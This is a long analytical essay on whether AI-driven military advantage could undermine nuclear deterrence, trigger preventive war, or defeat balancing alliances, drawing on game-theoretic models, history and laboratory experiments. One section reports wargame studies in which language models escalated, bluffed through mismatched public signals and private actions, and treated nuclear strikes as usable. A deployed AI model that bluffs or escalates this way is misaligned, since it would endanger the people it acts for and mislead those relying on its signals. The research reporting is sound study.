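If an attack could disable an army in minutes, rulers who wait for confirmation may lose the means to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a thought experiment in which history runs ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had needed to decide within 24 hours, its course would have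 been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

Machines can decide faster than people, and some rulers may want them to make launch decisions. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system was supposed to launch a retaliatory strike by itself if an attack appeared to have destroyed the country's leadership. Rendall and his coauthors think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites recent experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because humans then have less control. Reducing human control makes it less likely that someone will lose their nerve, but it also makes it less likely that someone will notice a false alarm. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance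 of Terror* warns that leaders under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgment, so keeping a human in charge helps less than it seems to.

### Whether nuclear weapons would still be a backstop

The most likely rivals in AI already have nuclear weapons, which might prevent conquest regardless of how their robots compare. *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article by Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examines this possibility. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they explained why they think AI will probably not undo nuclear deterrence, though they stress how uncertain this is. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's wealth, but Washington still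 cannot dictate to the Russian or North Korean government on the matters it cares about most.

To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the rival's whole arsenal, cut its leaders off from their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival fired back. Destroying the arsenal means finding all of it at once, including every submarine, since a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites to look for submarines, but the search area is tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. Nuclear submarines have such trouble detecting one another that they sometimes collide.

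AI seems better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, since the United States probably collects more images than its analysts can examine. Russia and China can respond cheaply by hanging nets over roads, building decoys, or driving the trucks faster. Having many launchers also helps them. If an attacker has an independent probability $q$ of destroying each of $n$ launchers, it destroys them all with probability $q^n$. With 100 launchers and a 99% chance against each, it has only a 37% chance of destroying every one. A 99% chance of complete success would require a 99.99% chance against each launcher. In reality the chances would not be independent, because a new sensor might find every truck, or a good decoy might fool the sensor everywhere. The attacker could not learn which would happen without starting the war.

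Leaders are also hard to cut off from their nuclear forces. Some command bunkers lie 700 meters underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit, and the American command network has more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command. Even a successful cyberattack might only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may contain instructions to retaliate.

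Missile defense has less than 30 minutes to stop possibly hundreds of missiles flying among decoys at 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, could cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Amadori and colleagues quote on the dominance doctrine, expects robot factories to change this by building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. His argument is strongest if automation makes interceptors almost free, but the other side's factories could do the same for decoys. Its rulers would also see such a large shield being built and have time to respond, perhaps by smuggling a bomb into a port.

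Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks that a large lead could undo mutual assured destruction. A first strike that removed the other side's ability to retaliate could start and finish a war within hours. The dispute is partly about how much retaliation would deter an attacker. Many academics hold that if even 10% of Russia's weapons got through, the United States would have won nothing worth having. American policy has long followed damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. On this view, AI could weaken deterrence without finding every missile, because a leader who expected five warheads in return instead of 300 might make threats that would otherwise be empty.

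The two camps also disagree about deception. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang list a "fog of war machine", an AI that produces elaborate deceptions, among the weapons that could undermine nuclear deterrence. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports that Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, expects such a machine to help deterrence hold. An attacker who cannot trust its own sensors cannot count on a disarming strike. Geist is probably right about deliberate attacks, but a government that cannot trust its early-warning system might also fire because of a false alarm.

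Winter-Levy and Lalwani are least confident about what would happen if AI improved faster than a rival could adapt. One side has had a partial, temporary advantage before. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean, but it could never be sure of destroying them all. An AI that got much better at reading existing satellite images would be more dangerous than a missile shield, because the other side might not notice the improvement. Even then, leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested system. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

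The two also cite the American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan to show that better technology does not always bring political control. This is weaker evidence about automated force, because both enemies outlasted an army whose soldiers were dying far from home, and an occupation by robots might not have that problem.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argues that if advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world. It also argues that if AI breaks nuclear deterrence, countries will run great risks to keep their ability to strike back, endangering everyone, whoever is ahead. Even without breaking deterrence, automated weapons could provoke a nuclear response by attacking sites connected with nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association writes that India launched such an attack in its 2025 war with Pakistan.

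Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no company does. An elite without them would need a nuclear ally or a very strong defense.

### When a declining power prefers to fight now

Deterrence can also fail when one side expects to become weaker relative to the other. Arden's rulers might leave Borland alone if the balance of power were stable, but attack if they expected Borland to overtake them. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Borland would willingly promise to be generous later, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger. Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war.

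A small model shows how large the shift must be. Arden and Borland divide an income worth 1 in each of two periods. In each period Borland offers Arden a share, which Arden either accepts or rejects by going to war. The winner of a war takes all the income from then on. War costs Arden $c$ whenever it happens. Arden would win with probability $p$ in the first period and $p-D$ in the second. Both sides know these numbers, and neither values the future less than the present.

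In the second period, war would be worth $p-D-c$ to Arden, so Borland offers exactly that and Arden accepts. War in the first period would give Arden both periods' income with probability $p$, so it is worth $2p-c$. To keep the peace, Borland must therefore offer a first-period share $x$ such that

$$x+(p-D-c)\ge 2p-c,\qquad\text{which means}\qquad x\ge p+D.$$

Borland cannot hand over more than the whole of the first period's income, so $x$ cannot exceed 1. Arden prefers to fight now if

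$$D>1-p.$$

Suppose Arden's chance of winning is now 0.7, so war now is worth $1.4-c$ to it. If that chance will fall by 0.5, Arden attacks, because even if Borland offers it all the income now, Arden gets only $0.2-c$ later, for a total of $1.2-c$. If the chance will fall by 0.2, peace can be worth up to $1.5-c$ to Arden, and Borland can prevent an attack by giving it 90% of the income now.

The cost of war, $c$, does not appear in the condition because Arden loses $c$ if it fights now and has to accept $c$ less from Borland if it waits. This is true only while $c$ is no larger than $p-D$. If $c$ is larger, Arden's threat to fight later is not credible, and Borland will give it nothing in the second period. Peace is then worth at most 1 to Arden, so it fights now only if $2p-c>1$. When Arden's chance of winning is 0.7, no decline makes it attack if $c$ is more than 0.4. Nuclear weapons could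 prevent a preventive war by raising $c$, and cheap robot armies without nuclear weapons behind them could make one more likely.

The result also depends on how the two sides bargain. If Arden could claim everything both sides saved by avoiding a war in the second period, it would attack only if $D$ exceeded $1-p+c_A+c_B$, where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are now the two sides' war costs. The model also excludes deals that would slow the shift, such as a limit on Borland's data centers.

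With a fall of 0.5, the two could still avoid war if Borland could bind itself to give Arden $0.4-c$ in the second period, instead of $0.2-c$. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes technology that might make some promises of this kind enforceable. A tamper-proof case would hold each AI chip and a second processor that checks what the chip is doing. The processor could refuse to run a large training job unless several states approved. It could also let a leading country give its rival permanent access to a model without letting the rival copy it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say that early ones may be less secure. The method is harder to apply to drones, because an army might replace their chips once a war began.

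History gives some support to the worry about preventive war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, though neither attack happened.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons governments might also hold back over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A cyberattack on a rival's AI program might not destroy it, and bombing its data centers would mean attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might think a similar gamble worthwhile if it saw signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Taiwan would add to the danger, because China claims it and it makes a large share of the world's advanced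 chips.

War is one of three risks they see in an AI race, along with being overtaken by a rival and losing control of the AI itself. If Borland, in its hurry, built a superintelligence it could not control, Arden would be in danger too, so Arden might attack to prevent that failure as well as to prevent Borland's success. They also doubt that China is currently trying to win a race to superintelligence. If American talk of a race convinced Beijing that it had to race, that talk would help create the shift in power that Americans are warning about.

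### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to deter a bid for dominance without threatening a general war. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to monopolize superintelligence can expect its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. The rivals would escalate in steps. They would begin by spying on the developer, and next might secretly corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. If that did not work, they could openly hack the data center's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at the building, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

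Proponents of deterrence through sabotage believe that rival states are already in a standoff by default. No one can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that such a standoff may arise by default. The threat alone might then lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects. Such deterrence would work best against enormous, centralized training projects, but rulers could still use the AI they already had, including against their own populations.

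Critics doubt that a state could tell when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a data center that trains a dangerous model may look like one that serves ordinary customers. A project could also improve quickly through better software, without any change visible by satellite. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect espionage to supply most of the missing information, since spies could read employees' messages at most AI companies by exploiting an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone. They also suggest inspections by AI systems that would report whether a project was following the rules without revealing its secrets. These are reasonable answers for today's companies, but they may work less well against a government project that expects sabotage and hides its staff, messages and buildings.

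It is also unclear where the red line would be. Rivals who attack too early will be attacking ordinary AI research, but if they wait too long, the project may already have an AI that can defend it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states distinguish destabilizing projects from everyday services and use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also want the steps of retaliation to be common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. But they describe those steps in much more detail than the point at which retaliation should begin.

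The most serious objection is escalation. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would go to war over a rival's research, and the critics they cite include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who wrote *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). The threat of a missile strike won't deter a rival that doesn't believe it, and if a state carries it out, the victim may retaliate against something other than a data center. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose reducing this danger by developing cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary, and by moving data centers away from cities. They also compare MAIM to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers agreed to limit their defenses. States could similarly agree not to fortify their data centers.

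They prefer quiet sabotage partly because training runs often go wrong anyway, which gives the attacker cover. But if Borland believes that its training run failed through bad luck, it will try again. Secret sabotage can delay Borland's project, but it won't deter Borland unless Borland knows that Arden did it and would do it again. To gain deterrence, Arden would have to give up some secrecy, and with it some of the protection from escalation.

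MAIM also threatens less permanent damage than mutual assured destruction, because a country that loses a data center may have copies of the model elsewhere. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They see it as a way to gain time and push states toward verification.

### How language models behave in simulated crises

If rulers let AI advise them or act for them, deterrence will depend partly on how the AI responds to threats. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with models that are now long out of date. In each simulation, copies of the same language model made the decisions for eight imaginary nations over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that included trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The study tested five models in three scenarios,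 which began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. All five models escalated in some form, often unpredictably, and most did so even without an initial crisis. They tended to get into arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, sometimes justifying violence as deterrence.

Payne, of King's College London, tested more recent models in a longer and more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice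 with a more aggressive one, without any indication to the opponent that this was an accident.

The models bluffed readily. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and conflict sped up when both sides had a record of doing what they said they would. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence. They treated nuclear weapons as usable, although all-out strategic attacks were rare.

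Deadlines changed the results. In open-ended games, Claude won every match against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. In games with a deadline, Claude won 33% and GPT-5.2 won 75%. Payne reports that one model seemed passive when it had unlimited time but was willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when a deadline meant defeat. Its position resembles that of the declining power in the two-period example, which has to fight now or accept less later. However, there were only 21 games, and the two kinds of game also had different storylines.

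Both experiments tested models, so they don't show how states would behave. The models had no cities to lose, no generals to persuade and no voters, and Rivera and colleagues warn that their results depend on the simulation's setup and the wording of the instructions. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) also found aggression when they compared models with people. As Payne summarizes it, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and small changes in the scenario had a large effect on the models. A government that relied on such models would need to know how its rival's model interprets a threat as well as how its own does.

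## Alliances among rival powers against the strongest

If deterrence breaks down and one power pulls ahead, the hopeful reply depends on its third premise, that the others will combine against the leader. Suppose Arden is building robots so fast that it could soon defeat either Borland or Corland, though not both at once. Borland and Corland could ally against Arden, but each also has two other options.

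In 1805, the states around Napoleon's France responded to its power in different ways. Britain, Austria and Russia allied against it, which political scientists call balancing. Bavaria fought on the French side, and its ruler soon became a king. Joining the stronger side in this way is called bandwagoning. Prussia left the fighting to others, which is called buck-passing. Napoleon beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz that December, and the following autumn he destroyed the Prussian army in a few weeks.

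A state balances, or joins others against the leader, if it fears the leader's future power more than the harm it would suffer by resisting now. It bandwagons, or sides with the leader, if it expects a share of the spoils, or if it thinks the leader will win anyway and hopes to be spared. States are tempted to pass the buck, leaving others to fight, because every state the leader threatens benefits from the leader's defeat, but only those that fight suffer the losses.

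Game theorists call a simple version of this problem the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose any one of $n$ powers could stop Arden by itself, that stopping Arden is worth 1 to each of them, and that whoever acts pays a cost $c$. A power that acts gets $1-c$. A power that waits gets 1 unless all the others wait too. If each acts with the same probability $q$, acting and waiting are equally good when

$$(1-q)^{n-1}=c,$$

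and the chance that nobody acts is $c^{\,n/(n-1)}$. If acting costs half of what is at stake, nobody acts 25% of the time with two powers, 35% with three and 42% with five. Adding more powers therefore does not make a response more likely, unless they can agree in advance on who will act.

Borland has less reason to wait for others to act if the alliance needs every member, because it then knows that the alliance will lose without it. But Arden can then break the alliance by winning over a single member, which depends on whether that member would believe Arden's promises.

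### A model of alliances without promises

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modeled this problem in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006; final version published 2008). They had juntas and ruling cliques in mind, but the model also fits sovereign states, because no court can make allies in either setting keep their word.

Each player $i$ has a fixed amount of power $\gamma_i$, and a coalition's power $\gamma_X$ is the sum of its members' powers. Under majority rule, a coalition $X$ wins within a larger group $Y$ if

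$$\gamma_X>\tfrac12\,\gamma_Y.$$

The winners permanently remove everyone else. Because they cannot make binding promises, some of them can then remove the others in the same way. Once the removals stop, each remaining member $i$ gets a share of the income equal to $\gamma_i/\gamma_X$, that member's power divided by the group's total power.

A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller coalition that is both self-enforcing and strong enough to win within it. This sounds circular, but we can work it out from the bottom up. A single ruler is always self-enforcing, which tells us which pairs are, and the pairs tell us which groups of three are. Let $M(N)$ be all the winning, self-enforcing coalitions smaller than the whole group $N$. The ruling coalition is

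$$\varphi(N)=\arg\min_{X\in M(N)\cup\{N\}}\gamma_X,$$

which means the least powerful coalition that can both win and last. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays. The rule picks the least powerful one because a member's share is larger when its partners are weaker. Any two majorities have at least one member in common, and that member prefers the weaker majority. The model assumes that no two coalitions have exactly equal power.

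If Borland has a power of 4 and Corland has a power of 3, Borland has more than half of the total of 7, so it removes Corland and rules alone. The same happens with any two unequal powers.

With Arden added at a power of 5, the total is 12, and any two of the three could remove the third. Corland and Borland, for example, have 7 together. But Corland, the weaker of the two, refuses because Borland would then remove it. Corland and Borland each refuse to join Arden for the same reason, so all three stay. Acemoglu and his coauthors write that a coalition is self-enforcing precisely because its winning sub-coalitions are not. They conclude that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

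If we add a fourth country, Dunland, with a power of 10, the total rises to 22. Dunland is by far the strongest but has less than half the total, so it needs at least one ally. If it allied with Arden, it would have 10 of their combined 15 and could remove Arden at once. Even with both Arden and Borland, it would have 10 of 19, still a majority. No country can therefore safely join Dunland, whatever it offers. Arden, Borland and Corland together have 12, which is enough to win, and their alliance is self-enforcing, so they remove Dunland and stay together.

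This is the best formal support I can imagine for the third premise, but the example is fragile. If Corland collapsed after the victory, perhaps because a cyberattack disabled its robots, only Arden and Borland would be left, and Arden would rule alone. Something similar happened in Rome. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus shared power until Crassus died in battle in 53 BC. Caesar and Pompey were at war four years later, though they also had other reasons to fight.

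The model also holds each player's power fixed, although the third premise is about a leader that is growing. Suppose that in the world of 3, 4 and 5, everyone knows Arden will grow from 5 to 8. It will then be stronger than the other two combined and will remove both. Borland would like to act now, while it and Corland still have 7 against 5. But Corland has no reason to help, because it loses to Borland if they act and to Arden if they wait, so the alliance can fail to form even though both foresee this.

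### What changes when war is costly or uncertain

In the basic model, removing a rival costs nothing and the stronger side always wins. Adding a cost of war makes the existing set of powers more stable. Corland's share of the total income is 3/22, or about 14%, with Dunland in the group and 3/12, or 25%, without it. If the war would cost Corland more than this gain of about 11% of the total income, Corland does better by staying out. Arden and Borland then have only 9 of the 22 against Dunland's 10, so they cannot remove Dunland, and all four powers remain.

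Even two powers can coexist if the stronger would lose more in a war than it would gain by winning. By removing Corland, Borland would raise its share from 4/7 to everything, a gain of about 43% of the total. Nuclear weapons probably keep the losses from war well above that level, but cheap robot armies alone might not.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to its power. The alliance against Dunland then wins with probability 12/22, and Corland gets 3/12 of the income if it does. Its expected share is

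$$\frac{12}{22}\times\frac{3}{12}=\frac{3}{22},$$

exactly what it has already. The 12s cancel whatever the alliance's strength, so with these odds no coalition gains on average by fighting, and any cost at all makes war a loss.

If a small advantage in numbers is decisive, the original model is closer to the truth. By Lanchester's square rule, 12 units beat 10 of equal quality and have between six and seven left. But if Corland's robots did most of the fighting, too few of the survivors might be Corland's for the group of three to hold. Each ally therefore has a reason to let the others attack first, even after joining.

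### Where balancing has worked and failed

The balance-of-power theorist Kenneth Waltz claimed in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance in every century we can contemplate. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth set out to disprove this in *The Balance of Power in World History* (2007) by looking beyond modern Europe. A companion article, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), used eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found that the record did not fit any theory that international systems tend toward balance.

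An alliance may defeat the strongest power only after that power has conquered some of its rivals. This happened with Assyria between 900 and 600 BC, one of the cases in the book by Kaufman and colleagues. In 853 BC Damascus, Hamath, Israel and several smaller kingdoms joined to fight the Assyrian army at Qarqar and seem to have stopped it for a time. About 120 years later, Damascus and Israel again opposed Assyria, but the king of Judah paid the Assyrians to help him against them. Assyria took Damascus in 732 BC and Israel's capital about ten years later. An alliance of Babylonians and Medes finally destroyed the Assyrian capital in 612 BC, more than a century after both kingdoms had fallen.

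Wohlforth and colleagues' explanations for such failures include free riding, slowness in copying a rival's methods, and uncertainty about which state was the real threat. They also found that conquerors often stopped for reasons unrelated to balancing, such as being unable to govern what they had taken. An Assyrian king needed governors, garrisons and tax collectors in every province, and any of them might rebel. This weakens the hopeful reply, because automated policing and administration would remove much of that limit. Past failures to build a world empire may therefore make a future one look harder than it would be.

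The best evidence for the third premise comes from Europe. In a 2005 article, the political scientists Jack Levy and William Thompson studied alliances among the European great powers from 1495 to 1999. They found that the powers generally allied against states that threatened to dominate the continent, such as the Habsburg empire, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany. They found this pattern only when the leading state was strong enough to threaten the others' independence.

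In a 2010 article, Levy and Thompson got a different result for the leading sea power. Great powers seldom allied against it, and when it was more dominant at sea, the alliances against it were fewer and smaller. They explain this by arguing that sea powers mostly want access to markets and cannot easily occupy another great power. No grand alliance formed against Britain in the nineteenth century or against the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed.

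A country that leads in AI could resemble either kind of power. If Arden sold its neighbors cheap and useful AI services, they might see it as a trading partner, as many countries saw Britain. But Britain's navy could not march inland, whereas Arden could switch its data centers and factories from commercial work to designing and building an army. By the time its neighbors saw Arden as a threat like Napoleon, they might depend on its services.

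### How Qin defeated an alliance of its rivals

Ancient China is the clearest case of alliances failing to stop the strongest state. In *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005), the political scientist Victoria Hui compared the Chinese states of 656 to 221 BC with the European states of AD 1495 to 1815. In both regions, states fought constantly and made and broke alliances. One Chinese state, Qin, ended up ruling all the others, while Europe stayed divided.

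Hui argues that other states' balancing and the rising cost of expansion hold back a would-be conqueror. The conqueror can overcome both by reforming itself, dividing its enemies, and using bribery and deceit. Which side prevails depends on what each does, so neither balance nor domination is the natural outcome.

Qin became the strongest state after its minister Shang Yang began reorganizing it for war in 356 BC. Peasants paid taxes directly to the state and served in its army. Qin's rivals understood the danger well enough to have names for alliances against Qin ("vertical") and alliances with it ("horizontal"). Five states attacked Qin together in 318 BC and failed. In 284 BC Qin joined some of its rivals in an alliance against Qi, the strongest state in the east and the one best able to lead them against Qin. The alliance crippled Qi, which never fully recovered.

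In 247 BC Lord Xinling, a prince of Wei, led an alliance of five states to victory over Qin. According to the ancient historian Sima Qian, Qin then paid agents in Wei to spread rumors that the prince wanted the throne, and the king removed him from command. Qin conquered the six remaining major states one after another between 230 and 221 BC. It had bribed officials in Qi to keep that state out of the fighting, and Qi surrendered last, when no other major state was left to help it.

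European rulers competed just as fiercely, but for a long time they raised forces by hiring mercenaries, selling public offices and borrowing money they could not repay, which weakened them. Philip II of Spain, the richest monarch in Europe, defaulted on his debts several times. France came closest to repeating Qin's success after it introduced mass conscription in 1793. It took its enemies more than twenty years and a series of failed alliances to defeat Napoleon for good.

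The comparison suggests that Europe's balance owed a good deal to the inefficiency of its strongest states, and that a dominant state can stay ahead of an alliance by targeting its members individually. AI could make Qin's methods much easier to use, since a system with data on every minister's debts and grudges could write a different rumor for each. The defenders could also use AI to detect such campaigns, and we don't know which side would have the advantage.

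Qin is one case, and a historian could cite many in which balancing worked. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a Duck of Minerva blog post whose writer also reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of balance-of-power theory. A weaker version is consistent with the evidence, but only if it drops the claim that the pressures Waltz described will produce a balance. The hopeful reply needs the strong version, because a single successful conqueror would disprove it.

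### What people do in laboratory contests

An experiment at the University of Hawaii tested a nearly exact version of the model by Acemoglu and his coauthors. In it, 132 students played in groups of three, with powers of 20, 35 and 45. As in the example with 3, 4 and 5, nobody has a majority and the theory predicts that all three will stay. The players proposed coalitions, voted on them, and usually divided a pot of \$5 in proportion to power. Each session had up to 15 games, with new partners and new powers each time.

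All three players stayed together in about 30% of the early paid games and 40% of the later ones. More than half of the first few games ended with one player taking everything. The player with 35 proposed a pair with the weakest player 73% of the time, and about half of the weakest players accepted. When the weakest player proposed this pair and the proposal passed, the stronger partner went on to take everything 79% of the time.

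The betrayers had a reason to betray. Players with a power of 35 earned \$2.84 on average by proposing a pair with the weakest player, compared with \$1.75 from an agreement among all three, because enough people accepted bad offers. Players did learn, and the proportion who mostly followed the theory's strategy rose from 41% to 55%. Raising the pot to \$50 in the last game also seemed to help. In 62% of those games all three stayed, although that result was not significant in every statistical test. Rulers deciding on a war would have far more at stake, but they might not get repeated chances to learn.

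Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, tested whether a player can be too strong to find allies. They put 240 participants at Wuhan University in groups of four. In each group, the strong player had either 7 or 9 votes and the other three had 4 each. The strong player needed one partner to win, while the weak players could win without it only if all three joined. In some sessions, the players agreed on a coalition and how to divide the prize at the same time. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize afterwards, when members with more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes could impose a division.

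Under that two-thirds rule, a strong player with 7 votes has 64% of the votes in a pair and must bargain with its partner, while one with 9 votes has 69% and can take everything. The player with 9 votes was in the winning coalition significantly less often than the player with 7 when the prize was divided later, but there was no significant difference when the division was binding from the start. Letting the players announce in advance how they meant to divide the prize did not solve the problem.

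This is Dunland's predicament, and it supports the third premise. It also shows a risk in making promises enforceable. Petrie and colleagues' tamper-proof chips could help prevent wars by letting a declining power trust a rising one, but they could also let Dunland guarantee Corland a permanent share. Corland would then have no reason to join the others against Dunland, which could help Dunland dominate.

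Victorious allies also tend to fight over the winnings. In 1912 Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro defeated the Ottoman Empire, and the next year Bulgaria fought its former allies over the territory. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2013), in *Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied such quarrels in the laboratory. Two equally strong allies who had just beaten an enemy fought each other 24% of the time when they could share the prize equally, and 55% of the time when the proposed division was 70 to 30.

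Having an ally can also make people more willing to fight. *Do groups fight more?* (Ke, Morath and Seelos, 2023) let players choose between a contest and a safe alternative, and kept the expected gains from fighting the same. Players chose conflict more often when they would fight in a group than alone. An alliance formed for defense might therefore attack when its members would not have attacked separately.

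Even if an alliance matches the strongest power, peace does not automatically follow. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015) had 288 participants in Munich bargain in pairs over a prize, with a costly contest if they failed to agree. In half of the sessions, the two were almost equally strong. In the other half, one had much lower costs of fighting, which in theory gave it a 78% chance of winning. Some pairs could only accept or reject a division that the experimenters proposed, while in other pairs each participant made a demand.

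| | Almost equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| **Experimenters propose a division** | 33.6% ended in conflict | 35.9% ended in conflict |
| **Players make their own demands** | 26.9% ended in conflict | 53.2% ended in conflict |

When the players made their own demands, conflict was about twice as common between unequal players as between equal ones. When they had to accept or reject a proposed division, the balance of strength made no significant difference to how often conflict occurred, and the weaker player refused more often. A proposed division that reflected the players' strengths had much of the effect in preventing conflict that equal strength had in the other sessions. The experiment had no alliances, so it provides evidence about the effects of a balance but not about whether anyone would create one.

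### Whether rivals would notice an AI leader in time

In the model, the historical cases and the experiments, balancing is most likely when the leader threatens everyone but is still weaker than the others combined, and when the allies have some reason to believe that they will not be one another's next victims. The players in the model always recognize when these conditions hold, but many of the students in Hawaii and several kings who faced Qin did not.

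Timing may be the hardest condition for AI powers to meet. Under majority rule, an alliance of everyone else can win only while the leader has less than half of all power. A leader with a third of the total has half as much power as the others combined, so it reaches half of the total once its power relative to theirs doubles. The others have only that long to notice, negotiate and arm, whether the doubling takes ten years or four months. Prussia stayed neutral in 1805 and took more than seven years to join the alliance that finally drove Napoleon out of Germany.

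The other powers would also have to agree on which one is the greatest threat, which is hard when so much of an AI power's strength can't be seen from outside. The United States leads in chips and models and China leads in factory robots, so a third country could reasonably fear either. The states that joined Qin in attacking Qi in 284 BC misjudged which of the two was the greater threat, and Qin later conquered them all.

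Secrecy about weapons can strengthen deterrence but weaken alliances. Abbink (2019) ran an arms-race experiment in which two players could buy weapons and then destroy nearly all of each other's earnings. Deterrence was stronger when the players could not see each other's stockpiles, perhaps because an attacker could not be sure of being ahead. But third parties who cannot see a power's stockpile cannot tell when to unite against it. If powers hid their automated forces well, there might be fewer surprise attacks but also weaker alliances.

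Improving economic prospects could also make rivals slower to react. In a game about power rivalry that Villeval and her coauthors designed, players challenged a rival most often when their economic prospects were declining and least often when they were improving. If AI made every country richer for a few years, few might want to confront the one getting ahead.

Even if an alliance formed in time, its members might hold back their best AI models from each other. Austria could lend Britain an army and take it home after the war, but if Borland gives Corland a copy of its best model so that they can fight Arden together, Corland can keep the copy. Sharing models would strengthen the alliance quickly, but it would also change which ally was stronger afterwards.

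Countries without large AI programs could act earlier by withholding something the leader needs. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used to make the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. So far, governments have used this power mostly to help the leader. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking equipment to China. They had their own security reasons and a long alliance with Washington, but in terms of the third premise, they were helping the strongest AI power stay ahead of its nearest rival.

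## Rival powers that leave each other's subjects alone

If deterrence and alliances permanently prevent Arden, Borland and Corland from conquering one another, their rulers can stop worrying about invasion and concentrate on controlling their own people. George Orwell described this outcome within three months of Hiroshima, and it is still the main objection to the hopeful view that rivalry would stop an elite from ruling by automated force.

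### Orwell's argument about the bomb

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, Orwell wrote that the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make. He proposed that, with some exceptions, expensive weapons favor despotism and cheap ones give common people a chance. He thought the American and French revolutions had been possible because gunsmiths could make muskets almost anywhere. Tanks, battleships and bombers need heavy industry, so they strengthen the state against the individual and rich countries against poor ones. By his count, five states could fight a major war in 1939, but only three could in 1945.

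Orwell expected two or three superstates to own the atomic bomb and divide the world, because only three or four countries had enough industry to build one. In his view, a bomb as cheap as a bicycle might instead have broken up the centralized police state, or civilization along with it. He thought the superstates were more likely to agree tacitly never to use the bomb on one another than to fight the bigger wars many people feared, and that they would use or threaten it only against people who could not retaliate. Because the bomb's owners would be military equals and everyone else would lose the power to revolt, he feared an age "as horribly stable as the slave empires of antiquity".

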